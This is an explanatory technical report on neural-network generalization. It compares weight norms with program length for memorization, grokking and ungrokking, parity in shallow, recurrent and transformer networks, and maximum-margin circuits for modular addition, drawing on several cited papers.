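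Narrow networks also need to be steeper to memorize examples, where steepness is the fastest rate at which the output changes with the input. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a network with one hidden layer of k neurons can fit n random labels only if its steepness is at least of order √(n/k), for inputs of length 1. With n/d neurons that is √d, or 100 in the example, while with n neurons it is a constant. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this for ReLU networks up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs needed a limit on the size of the weights. This one doesn't, because neurons with different creases can't cancel each other everywhere, so a crease can be at most twice as sharp as the function is steep. A network whose function isn't steep can therefore always be rewritten with moderate weights, and narrow networks can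 represent too few such functions to fit random labels. Duplicate neurons don't help, because the bound depends on the number of distinct creases.

### The critical dataset size

A general rule has a fixed norm, while the norm of a lookup table grows with the number of examples, n. If the rule has strength S and memorizing the examples requires a norm of about √(n/d), the two norms cross when n is of order S²d. For "copy entry one", S is 1 and the norms cross at n = d, as in the table of accuracies.

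*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) makes the same comparison in transformers. It treats a trained network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorizes and one that implements the rule, and defines a circuit's efficiency by how large a score it gives the correct answer for a given weight norm. A new example that the rule already gets right requires no change to the rule's circuit. The memorizing circuit has to change for almost every new example, so it should need more norm to keep the same scores. The two circuits are equally efficient at what the paper calls the critical dataset size. With fewer examples than that, weight decay should favor the memorizing circuit.

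They measured both curves using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible questions. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorize. To get networks that only use the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which over 95% of the output came from the known trigonometric method (see the section on modular addition). At a fixed score, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with the number of examples, while the norm of the rule-based networks stayed flat. Results varied widely between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks reached the same score at a lower norm than the rule-based ones.

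A crossing explains which solution the network ends up with, but grokking also requires a delay. In a small simulation, Varma and colleagues gave the rule a norm of 1 and the lookup table a norm of 2, and made the rule slower to learn. Test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they raised the rule's norm to 4, test loss never fell. When the rule and the lookup table were learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

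### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions until they had learned the rule, then continued training on random subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 questions, with ten seeds per size. The networks kept the rule on the larger subsets, but on the smallest ones test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the transition came at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay, because stronger decay penalizes both circuits more. Nine other tasks gave similar results, and the transition size mostly didn't depend on weight decay there either.

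Ungrokking is strong evidence that low norm and short description can conflict in a trained network. Storing the answers to 390 questions takes about 2,700 bits, while the rule takes one line of code. The networks started with the rule, and training under weight decay replaced it with a lookup table of those answers.

Near the critical size, the theory allows two outcomes: one circuit takes over, or the two share the output. Which outcome has the lower norm depends on how the norm grows with the output. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying a circuit's output by c multiplies its squared norm by c^(2/κ), the exponent from the last section. If the squared norms of the two circuits add up, sharing gives a lower norm for κ below 2, and a single circuit does for κ above 2. Transformers don't fit this formula exactly, so Varma and colleagues tested the question by training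 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six ended with a clear mixture, which they call semi-grokking, and one of these had a test accuracy of 83%. Mixtures could also be temporary. A run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs (passes over the data), then its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%.

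The two tests give different critical sizes. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that started with the rule were still at 70% with only 800 to 1,000. In every run of a related comparison, starting from the rule led to a lower final training loss than starting from random weights. Training from scratch can therefore get stuck in a lookup table when a better solution exists. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

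### Later tests and objections

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, provide indirect support for the flat curve. On addition modulo 59, the weight norm at the moment of grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as they raised the share of questions used for training from 30% to 65%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a real delay between the two. The median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42. Weight decay was again lowering the norm anyway, so neither observation establishes a cause.

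Truong and colleagues also intervened on the norm, rescaling the weights after every step to hold it fixed. The networks grokked at every norm tested, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm, and the grokking time varied about 19-fold over the tested range. So grokking doesn't require the norm to fall to a particular value. This is compatible with the efficiency account, because at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit still produces larger scores and a lower loss. Adding layer normalization changed the effect, as expected, since the norm then no longer sets the scale of the function.

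The main objection is that grokking can happen without weight decay and while the norm rises, as in some of the experiments described earlier. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete for this reason. They suggest that an implicit bias of gradient descent also favors the efficient circuit. This would fit Lyu and Li's margin results, but Varma and colleagues didn't test their suggestion.

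In *When Data Falls Short*, networks trained on 20% of the questions had not generalized after 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. They generalized quickly from the same 20% when they learned from the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. The critical size therefore depends on more than the task. The experiment is weaker evidence against a crossing of norms, because a teacher's probabilities give the student far more information per example than the answers alone and change what it has to fit.

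Many reported thresholds may also depend on how long the researchers trained their networks. *When Data Falls Short* puts the minimum training set at about 25% of the questions, but some of Varma's networks generalized fully after training on 12% to 16% of them for millions of epochs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) explains the onset of grokking by a competition between the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize. There could be one threshold where these times are equal and another where the norms of the memorizing and generalizing solutions are equal, and an experiment with a fixed training budget can't easily separate them.

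The effect of width is unsettled too. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, repeated the addition task with networks of different widths. A network with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000 examples to reach near-perfect test accuracy, while one with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000, even though the wider networks could memorize more random labels. One possible reason is that width lowers the norm needed to implement the rule as well as the norm needed to memorize examples. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) finds the opposite trend in language models, where larger models need more data to generalize.

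Huang and colleagues also trained a network with a hidden size of 8, which was too small to memorize its 3,000 examples. In some runs it memorized part of them and then learned the rule, and its norm typically rose as it learned the rule. The training loss pushed the network toward the rule because the network couldn't fit the data any other way, so a preference for small weights wouldn't have been needed.

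### What makes a lookup table expensive

Memorizing random labels takes little norm mainly because the inputs have many dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a linear function can fit 100 random labels, so the R-norm is 0. If the 100 inputs are instead evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, the fit with the lowest R-norm connects neighboring points with straight lines. Its slope changes by 99 on average at each of the 98 interior points, which gives an R-norm of about 9,700. Random inputs in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a neuron with small weights can activate on one and not the others, while on a line it needs larger weights to switch on and off between close neighbors.

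Adding examples raises the norm needed to memorize them in any dimension, but slowly if there are many dimensions. At the √(n/d) rate, quadrupling the number of random examples doubles the strength. The weights also become very small as the dimension grows, and the limited precision of stored numbers eventually stops the norm from falling further.

Memorizing even a few examples can require a large total strength if similar inputs have opposite labels. A neuron's output changes by at most its strength per unit of distance, so the total strength is an upper bound on the network's steepness, as *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) notes. To fit labels +1 and −1 to two inputs a distance δ apart, the network needs a steepness of at least 2/δ. At a distance of 0.01, the total strength must therefore be at least 200. Two random sign inputs with 10,000 entries are about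 141 apart, so for them this minimum is only 0.014.

An unpenalized affine term can get around this for a single pair by supplying the steep slope. This doesn't work for three equally spaced points in a row with labels +1, −1 and +1, because the slope has to change from −2/δ to 2/δ, which takes a total strength of at least 4/δ. Modular addition has some of this structure, since changing one of the two numbers always changes the answer even though half of the input stays the same. With parity labels, flipping any one of the chosen bits reverses the answer.

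## Why parity has a short program and a high norm

A program can compute parity with one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the next input bit is 1. In Python, `sum(bits) % 2` is enough. If only some of the bits count, the program also has to specify them, which takes at most one extra bit per position.

If we write a set bit as −1 and an unset bit as +1, the parity of d bits is their product, which is +1 for an even number of set bits and −1 for an odd number. Ardeshir and colleagues study the R-norm of this product, the smallest total neuron strength a network with one hidden layer and a free affine term needs to represent it. They prove that this norm grows in proportion to d.

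### What one neuron can contribute

The proof starts from the correlation between parity and a single neuron, which is the neuron's output times the parity, averaged over all 2ᵈ inputs. For a neuron of strength 1, this correlation is at most 8/d.

1. Choose two bits and sort the inputs into groups of four that differ only in those two bits. Within each group, the parities are +1, −1, −1 and +1, or the reverse.
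2. An affine function contributes nothing on such a group. For ax₁ + bx₂ + c, the four terms are (a + b + c) − (a − b + c) − (−a + b + c) + (−a − b + c) = 0. A ReLU neuron is affine on any group where it stays on or stays off, so it contributes only on groups that its crease cuts.
3. A flat crease cuts few groups, and most entries in a list of d weights with norm 1 are small. For a suitable pair of bits, the crease cuts at most 4/√d of the groups, and the average contribution on those is at most 2/√d. The product is 8/d.

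With d = 10,000, the limit is 0.0008. An exact fit has a correlation of 1 with parity, and the free affine term contributes none of it, so the neuron strengths must add up to at least d/8, or 1,250, at any width. Even a network with a correlation of 0.1 needs a total strength of at least 125.

### One zigzag or many bumps

The simplest exact fit depends only on the sum of the inputs. With four bits, the sum can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the corresponding parities are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. Connecting these points with straight lines gives a zigzag with three kinks, and the slope changes by 2 at each one.

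For d bits, the zigzag has d − 1 kinks and needs one neuron for each. Each neuron gives all d inputs a weight of 1, so its input norm is √d and its strength is 2√d. The total is 2(d − 1)√d, which is 12 for four bits. For 10,000 bits it is about 2 million, or 1,600 times the lower limit.

No other function of a single direction can approximate parity with a much lower norm. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that any such function that stays within ½ of parity on every input has an R-norm of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2), or about 350,000 for 10,000 bits. If we start from the input at one end of the direction and flip its bits one at a time, we move steadily towards the other end, a distance of at most 2√d, while the parity changes sign d times. The function has to rise or fall with each flip within that distance, so it must be steep.

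Using many directions is cheaper. Take a list w of d signs, with d even, and consider the inputs that agree with w in exactly half of their entries. They all have the same parity, because each of them differs from w in d/2 places. If w is (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, they are the six inputs with two set bits. For these inputs w·x is 0, and for all others it is at least 2 in size. So a single bump, which peaks at w·x = 0 and reaches zero at ±2, can give the right answer on these inputs and 0 on all others. The bump takes three neurons with a total strength of 2√d. (Ardeshir and colleagues use a bump half as wide, which doubles the strength.)

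Each bump covers a share q of the inputs, about 0.8/√d. Each input is covered by the same share q of the bumps, so summing the bumps for all 2ᵈ choices of w and dividing by q·2ᵈ gives exactly the parity. The total strength is 2√d/q, or about 2.5d.

| Fit to all inputs, d = 10,000 | Neurons | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| One zigzag | **9,999** | 2,000,000 |
| Bumps in every direction | about 2^10,000 | **25,000** |
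| Lower limit for any network | any number | 1,250 |

The zigzag is wasteful because every kink adds the same amount to the norm, while most inputs have sums close to zero. With 10,000 bits, about 200 of the 9,999 kinks cover 95% of the inputs. The bumps use only the middle kink of each direction, where the inputs are most concentrated.

An approximate fit needs far fewer bumps. Ardeshir and colleagues show that on the order of d^(3/2) neurons, with a total strength still of order d, can stay within a fixed error on every input. With that many randomly chosen bumps, each input lies under about d of them, so random fluctuations stay small on all 2ᵈ inputs at once. They also build networks in between by averaging short zigzags instead of single bumps. Within that range, halving the number of neurons doubles the norm.

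Once d exceeds about 50, any fit that uses a single direction has a higher norm than the bumps. The lowest-norm fit must then use several directions, even though one is enough for an exact fit. All the low-norm fits that Ardeshir and colleagues construct need more neurons than the zigzag, but they do not prove that every low-norm fit does. Removing the free affine term changes the results only by constant factors, so that term isn't responsible for them.

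### Learning parity from a sample

A learner never has all 2ᵈ inputs when d is large. Suppose it has n random inputs of 10,000 bits, labeled with their parity. If n is 10,000, an affine function, which has an R-norm of zero, almost certainly fits them all. If n is 20,000, the cap construction from the last section, with 50 examples per neuron, has a total strength of about 57. Parity needs a total strength of at least 1,250, and the caps stay below that up to about 440,000 examples.

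The caps work as well on parity labels as on labels chosen by coin flips, because an input's parity gives no information about any d − 1 of its bits. Inputs with the same label are therefore no more alike, in any way that affects the caps, than inputs with different labels.

The limit on correlation implies that the lowest-norm fit generalizes badly. With 20,000 examples, its total strength is at most 57, so its correlation with parity over all inputs is at most 8 × 57/10,000, or about 0.05. Its mean squared error is then at least 0.91, compared with 1 for always answering 0. In general, a network can memorize n examples of d bits with a total strength at most on the order of n√(ln d)/d. Ardeshir and colleagues conclude that if n is well below d²/√(ln d), every lowest-norm fit has an error close to 1, with probability at least ½ over the choice of examples. For 10,000 bits, that threshold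 is about 33 million examples, ignoring constants.

The theorem is about squared error, not how often the output has the right sign. An output of 0.05 times the parity would always have the right sign but still have a squared error of about 0.9. The theorem doesn't exclude such an output, but the caps give no reason to expect one, since they respond to similarity with the training inputs.

A learner that knows the rule is a parity of some unknown set of bits needs far fewer examples. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, where the unknown for each bit is 1 if that bit is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Gaussian elimination solves the equations. With 10,010 random examples of 10,000 bits, the solution is unique with probability above 99.9%.

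Minimizing the R-norm does work with enough examples. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that on the order of d³ examples are enough for every lowest-norm fit to have a small error, once we clip its outputs to the range from −1 to 1. That leaves a gap between d² and d³, up to logarithms, which they expect a better way of memorizing would narrow. The near-optimal memorizing network of Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues has a total strength of order √(n/d), up to logarithms, which reaches d only when n is about d³. This suggests that the gap could close, up to logarithms. But their network allows a small average error, so it doesn't settle the question for exact fits.

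### A tree of gates and a loop

The high norm of parity belongs to networks with one hidden layer. With bits written as 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons compute the XOR of a and b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

This gate has six weights of ±1. A tree applies it to pairs of bits, then to pairs of results, and so on. For 1,024 bits the tree has ten hidden layers, 1,023 gates and 6,138 weights. Most of the weights are in the early layers, so we can reduce the norm by shrinking those and enlarging the few weights near the output to compensate. When every layer has the same norm, the squared L2 norm is about 1,240. (Switching to ±1 for inputs and output halves the first layer's weights and doubles the last layer's, which leaves this minimum unchanged.)

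A recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time with the same weights, needs only one gate to compute parity. It stores the parity r of the bits it has read and replaces r with |r − b| when the next bit b arrives. Its squared norm is 6 at any input length.

| Network for 1,024-bit parity | Non-zero weights | Squared L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, zigzag | about 1 million | 131,000 |
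| One hidden layer, bumps in every direction | more than 10³⁰⁰ | 5,100 |
| Tree of XOR gates | 6,138 | 1,240 |
| Recurrent network | **6** | **6** |

The squared norms for one hidden layer are twice the total strength, not counting biases and the affine term. Any such network needs a squared norm of at least d/4, which is 256 here, so there may be a one-hidden-layer network with a lower norm than the tree at this size. But the tree's squared norm grows more slowly, at roughly √d log d. With a million bits, it is about 80,000, while one hidden layer needs at least 250,000.

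Only the recurrent network matches the short program, because its architecture includes the same loop. The tree has to pay for every copy of the gate, and a single hidden layer has no intermediate results to reuse. (A later section covers looped networks in general.)

### Transformers: larger weights or more amplification

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't loop over its input in a single pass. It also combines positions by averaging. If its weights and position encodings are bounded and it has no layer normalization, flipping one of n input bits changes the result at any other position by only about 1/n. But flipping any bit reverses the parity, so the transformer has to reverse its answer in response to that small change.

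Layer normalization can supply the missing amplification. It turns the values 0.500 and 0.501 into −1 and 1, so a difference of 0.001 becomes a difference of 2. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) works out how this amplification trades off against the size of the weights. The analysis uses a function's average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, average sensitivity is n for parity, about √n for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

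The bound applies to the product of the average squared amplification and a constant that grows exponentially with some of the weight matrices. The product must be at least on the order of the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). This minimum doesn't grow with n for majority or for the first bit, but for parity it grows roughly like √n, so inputs 100 times longer require a product about ten times larger. Because the constant is exponential in the weights, a modest reduction in the norm can require a large increase in amplification.

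Hahn and Rofin found this trade-off in trained transformers by varying the weight decay, the learning rate and the input length. For parity, longer inputs required a larger norm, more amplification or both, while for less sensitive functions the length made no visible difference. In runs with 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly, together with a small but sharp rise in amplification. Weight decay then kept reducing the norm while the amplification rose exponentially. The network was already computing parity by then, so the falling norm doesn't mean that it found a simpler function. Amplification by layer normalization compensated for the smaller weights.

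These solutions are fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness, the average squared change in the output when they add small random numbers to the weights. They trained ten transformers for each input length they tested between 4 and 30 bits, and kept only those that learned the task. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. They also prove that, for any sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, even tiny random changes to the weights cause large errors once the inputs are long enough. This would explain why transformers trained on short strings fail on longer ones.

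Parity has a simple program in RASP, a language designed to mirror the operations of a transformer, so the lack of a short program does not explain why these transformers struggle with it. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and apply it to longer inputs. The difficulty disappears when the transformer can write down intermediate results. If it outputs the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only two values, the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

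Their theorems are about the limit of long inputs and the shape of the loss, not what training does. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It considers transformers with bounded weights that must give every answer by a fixed margin. Once the inputs are long enough, a transformer with randomly drawn weights will almost surely have some inputs on which no single bit flip changes its answer. Parity has no such inputs, so the set of weights that compute it at every length has zero volume.

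The same theorem rules out parities of only a few bits and even the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. So zero volume in the limit can't by itself explain why parity is so much harder at practical lengths. Still, the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained on parity did not reach its sensitivity, which is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's experiments.

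Transformers can compute parity in principle. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that one layer is never enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than about √n. An earlier construction needs only two layers and encodes each position as a fraction of the input length. Kozachinskiy et al. also give a four-layer construction with ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalization. Their construction is consistent with the trade-off because its position encodings can grow with the input length and the right answer's score can exceed the wrong answer's by an arbitrarily small amount.

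The norm grows faster with the number of relevant bits, k, than with the length of the input. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) construct a transformer in which attention averages the k relevant bits and a small ReLU network turns the average into a parity. The ReLU network has to distinguish k + 1 closely spaced values, so it becomes steeper as k grows. The squared norm of the construction grows at most like k³ and like the squared logarithm of the input length. This is an upper bound on the norm that parity needs, and the networks Lintilhac and Shaikh trained had norms and sharpness about a hundred times lower.

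They also derive upper bounds on test error. For the parity of all the bits, the bound grows linearly with input length if the model outputs intermediate steps, and exponentially if it answers in a single pass. An upper bound can't prove that the single-pass model fails, but the difference agrees with Hahn and Rofin's experiments.

### When only a few bits count

If the parity depends on only k of the n bits, the other n − k don't have to add anything to the norm. A zigzag over the k relevant bits has a total strength of 2(k − 1)√k, which is 12 for four bits, whether n is ten or ten thousand.

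Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove an exact result of this kind for networks whose neurons raise their input sum to the power k instead of applying a ReLU. They measure a network by taking the L2 norm of each neuron's weights, raising it to the power k + 1, adding up the results and taking the (k + 1)th root. As with weight decay in a ReLU network, splitting a neuron into copies doesn't change this norm. Among networks of norm 1 with at least 2^(k−1) neurons, the largest possible margin on the full set of inputs is

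k! · √(2/(k + 1)^(k+1)).

The total number of bits, n, doesn't appear in the formula. The reason becomes clear from what one neuron contributes to the average margin.

1. Let the neuron have input weights u₁, …, uₙ. Expanding (u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ)ᵏ gives many products of inputs, but only the product of all k relevant bits has any correlation with the parity. Its coefficient is k! times the product of the k relevant weights.
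2. A weight on an irrelevant bit adds to the norm and contributes nothing, so it must be zero.
3. For a fixed norm, the product of the remaining weights is largest when they are all the same size. The two output weights enter the product through their difference, which is largest when they are equal and opposite, and their combined norm also has to equal that size.
4. There are then k + 1 equal parts whose squares add up to 1, so each has size 1/√(k + 1). The output difference is √2 times this size, and multiplying everything together gives the formula.

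A single neuron also produces unwanted products, and the network needs 2^(k−1) neurons with different sign patterns to cancel them. For k = 2, two neurons are enough because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The margin is about 0.53 for k = 3 and 0.61 for k = 4. Both the activation function and the norm change with k, so the larger margin doesn't mean that longer parities are easier. Morwani and colleagues trained such a network on parities of four bits out of ten, with a penalty on this norm. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and its largest neurons had the predicted weights.

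The description length does depend on n, because a program has to specify which input bits are relevant. Specifying four input bits out of ten takes about 8 bits of description, and four out of 10,000 takes about 49. Adding irrelevant inputs therefore lengthens the description slightly and leaves the margin unchanged. This applies to the full set of 2ⁿ inputs. On a small sample, irrelevant bits give a network more ways to memorize, as in the last section, so the lowest-norm fit can still be a lookup table.

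### Fast oscillations

Parity is one of many functions that oscillate quickly and have a short formula. Another is cos(2πfx), which has a single input x and completes f oscillations as x goes from 0 to 1. In each oscillation its slope goes from −2πf to 2πf and back, so the total change of slope over all f oscillations, and hence the R-norm, is 8πf². The R-norm is about 25 for one oscillation, 2,500 for ten and 250,000 for a hundred, while the program only has to store a slightly longer number.

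When inputs have many ±1 entries, averaging over many directions can reduce the norm for a cosine as it does for parity. Consider cos(2πv·x/ρ), where every entry of v is ±1/√d and ρ is the period. Ardeshir and colleagues show that fitting it approximately along a single direction requires a norm on the order of √d/ρ², while averaging over many directions requires at most about √d/ρ, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the period therefore quadruples the norm required along a single direction but only doubles the upper bound for averaging.

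Averaging works here because v can be replaced by v + ρm for any list m of whole numbers. On sign inputs, this adds a whole number of periods, so the cosine's values stay the same while its direction changes. When ρ is 4/√d and d is even, the function is parity up to sign, and the two norms are again of order d^(3/2) and d.

### A random linear rule

A linear rule with random coefficients is the reverse case, with a long description and a low norm. Suppose the target is w·x with 10,000 inputs, and each coefficient is a random 16-bit number, scaled so that w has norm 1. Its R-norm is zero because the R-norm does not penalize affine functions. If it did, the total strength would be 2, the same as for the line f(x) = x. Parity on the same inputs has a norm of at least 1,250.

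The coefficients take 160,000 bits to write down, and there is almost never a much shorter description. Different coefficients give different functions, since flipping an input bit changes the output by twice that bit's coefficient. There are 2^160,000 such functions but fewer than 2^159,990 programs shorter than 159,990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a program more than 10 bits shorter than its list of coefficients.

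Minimizing the R-norm nevertheless learns this rule easily. Only affine functions have an R-norm of zero, and almost certainly only one of them fits 10,001 random examples. The lowest-norm fit then recovers all 160,000 bits of the rule. For parity, whose program is one line long, the lowest-norm fit to twice as many examples still has a squared error of at least 0.91.

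## Which circuits for modular addition have the largest margin

Modular addition also has a one-line program. Many circuits with one hidden layer implement this same rule exactly, some with eight neurons and others with hundreds. Of three natural candidates, one has the fewest parameters, another has the smallest L2 norm, and the third is smallest in the norm that Morwani and colleagues used for parity.

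### Adding angles on a circle

Imagine the numbers 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of p do. A network can use this to give each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. If p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, the score is 1 for the right answer and below 1 for every wrong one, so one frequency is enough to answer every question correctly. Frequencies k and p − k give the same scores, which leaves (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, or 56 for p = 113.

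With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The table shows the scores for p = 7, where an answer can be at most 3 steps from the right one around the circle.

| Steps from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

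Each frequency alone has a margin of 0.38. The wrong answers that score high differ between frequencies, so their high scores cancel in the sum, which has a margin of 3.5.

Neurons that square the sum of their inputs can compute these scores exactly. The cosine of x + y − z expands into four products, such as cos x · cos y · cos z. Each product takes two squaring neurons, as in the network for two-bit parity, so each frequency takes eight neurons.

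### The theorem

Morwani and colleagues analyze a network of such neurons on all p² questions, for any prime p above 2. Each neuron has a weight u for each first number, a weight v for each second number and a weight w for each answer, or 3p weights in all. For the question a + b, the neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² · w_c to the score of answer c.

They measure the network by its L2,3 norm, the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed L2 norms. This is the parity norm with the power set to 3. Halving a neuron's weights divides its output by eight, so eight half-weight copies have the same combined output and L2,3 norm as the original, but twice the ordinary squared L2 norm.

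With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest possible margin at an L2,3 norm of 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),

which is about 0.00023 for p = 113. The theorem also describes every network that reaches it:

- Each neuron's three lists of weights are cosine waves of equal height and the same frequency, and the shifts of the two input waves add up to the shift of the output wave.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

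To test this, Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons with p = 71 and a weak penalty on the L2,3 norm. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost every neuron ended with a single frequency. A weak penalty is appropriate because, by an earlier theorem they cite, the networks with the lowest penalized loss approach the largest margin for their norm as the penalty shrinks to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent finds those networks, and the researchers had to double the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient becomes tiny late in training.

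### How the proof works

The proof uses a weighting of the questions to derive an upper bound on the margin of any network, then gives a network that reaches this bound.

1. The margin is the smallest gap between the right answer and the best wrong one, so it can't exceed the average gap. The largest average gap that any network of norm 1 can achieve is therefore a ceiling on the margin. This holds for any weighting of the questions, and equal weights are enough here.
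2. The best wrong answer depends on all the neurons together. Replacing its score with the average score of the wrong answers can only widen the gap, so the ceiling stays valid. The total now splits into a separate contribution from each neuron.
3. Any list of p weights is a sum of waves with different frequencies. A neuron's contribution turns out to be a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of the three waves' heights at that frequency. For a fixed norm, this sum is largest when one frequency has all the weight. Sharing the squared norm equally between two frequencies gives two products of 0.35 times the original size, or 0.71 in total.
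4. All frequencies do equally well, so any mix of single-frequency neurons with the right heights and shifts reaches the ceiling on average. A mix with eight neurons for every frequency also has the same gap for every question and every wrong answer. Its margin therefore equals its average gap.

A circuit with one frequency reaches the same average. With p = 7, the average gap over the six wrong answers is 1.17 for frequency 1 alone, and 3.5 for the sum of three frequencies, which is again 1.17 per frequency. But the smallest gap for frequency 1 is only 0.38. For the smallest gap to equal the average, every wrong answer must have the same score, so the scores must form a single peak on a flat floor. That shape contains all the frequencies in equal amounts. Since an optimal neuron can supply only its own frequency, the network needs at least one neuron for each. (The paper's proof prints the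 height of the floor as 0. It is −½, as in the table, and only that value agrees with the theorem's formula.)

### Other groups

The integers under modular addition form a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements. Permutations form another, where the rule is to do one permutation after the other. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar theorem for groups like this, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, and it is irreducible if it can't be broken down into smaller representations.

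Let |G| be the number of elements and d the size of the matrices in each irreducible representation, leaving out the trivial one that assigns the number 1 to everything. The largest margin at an L2,3 norm of 1 is then

2 / (3√(3|G|) · S),

where S is the sum of d^2.5 over these representations. The six permutations of three objects have two such representations, of sizes 1 and 2, so S is 6.66 and the largest margin is about 0.024. Again each neuron uses one representation, and every representation appears.

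The second part of this result, that the network uses every representation, is less general than the first. It requires the representations to be real and to satisfy an inequality, which holds for permutations of up to five objects. Without that inequality, each neuron in a maximum-margin network still uses a single representation, but the network as a whole uses only some of them. So maximum-margin networks use every available representation for modular addition, but not in general.

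### One frequency, five or all 56

The theorem is about the L2,3 norm, and the circuits rank differently under other measures. Suppose a circuit uses F frequencies with equal strength and an identical set of eight neurons for each. For each wrong answer, add up 1 − cos over the circuit's frequencies, and let g be the smallest of these sums. At strength s the margin is sg, so a margin of 1 requires s = 1/g. Since a neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, each frequency adds an amount proportional to s to the cubed L2,3 norm and to s^(2/3) to the squared L2 norm. At a margin of 1, the cubed L2,3 norm is therefore proportional to F/g, and the squared L2 norm to F/g^(2/3).

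The table gives these values for p = 113, calculated for this report rather than taken from the paper. The last row is a lookup table that Morwani and colleagues describe. It uses two neurons for each of the 12,769 questions and can store any set of answers. Its weights are balanced here to give the lowest norm.

| Circuit | Neurons | Non-zero weights | Cubed L2,3 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
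| One frequency | **8** | **2,700** | 647 | 74.8 |
| Frequencies 1 and 15 | 16 | 5,400 | 11.6 | 6.46 |
| Frequencies 1, 3, 4, 16 and 49 | 40 | 13,500 | 2.95 | **3.52** |
| All 56 frequencies | 448 | 151,200 | **0.99** | 3.80 |
| Lookup table | 25,538 | 76,614 | 7.52 | 56.5 |

(The omitted constants are about 4,414 for the cubed L2,3 norm and 538 for the squared L2 norm. Multiplying 4,414 by 0.99 gives about 4,374, which is 1 divided by the theorem's margin.)

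The parameter count favors one frequency, the L2 norm favors this set of five over all 56, and the L2,3 norm favors all 56. Five frequencies may not be the best choice under L2, since the table covers only a few sets and assumes equal strengths.

A single frequency has a g of only 0.0015, so its weights must be very large to reach a margin of 1. Adding one well-chosen frequency raises g more than a hundredfold. The five frequencies have a g of 1.69, reached at the wrong answers two steps away. For any single frequency, 1 − cos averages 113/112 over the wrong answers, so g is at most 113/112 times F. F/g is therefore at least 112/113, or about 0.99, and only the full set reaches that bound.

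Under L2 there is a cost to spreading. Even if g rises in proportion to F, the cost F/g^(2/3) still grows like the cube root of F. Once a set has no strong competitors among the wrong answers, adding more frequencies makes it worse. The difference grows with p. For a prime near a million, using every frequency costs about 79, while some set of 110 frequencies costs at most 7.6. (With 110 frequencies chosen at random, there is a reasonable chance that every wrong answer scores less than half as much as the right one.)

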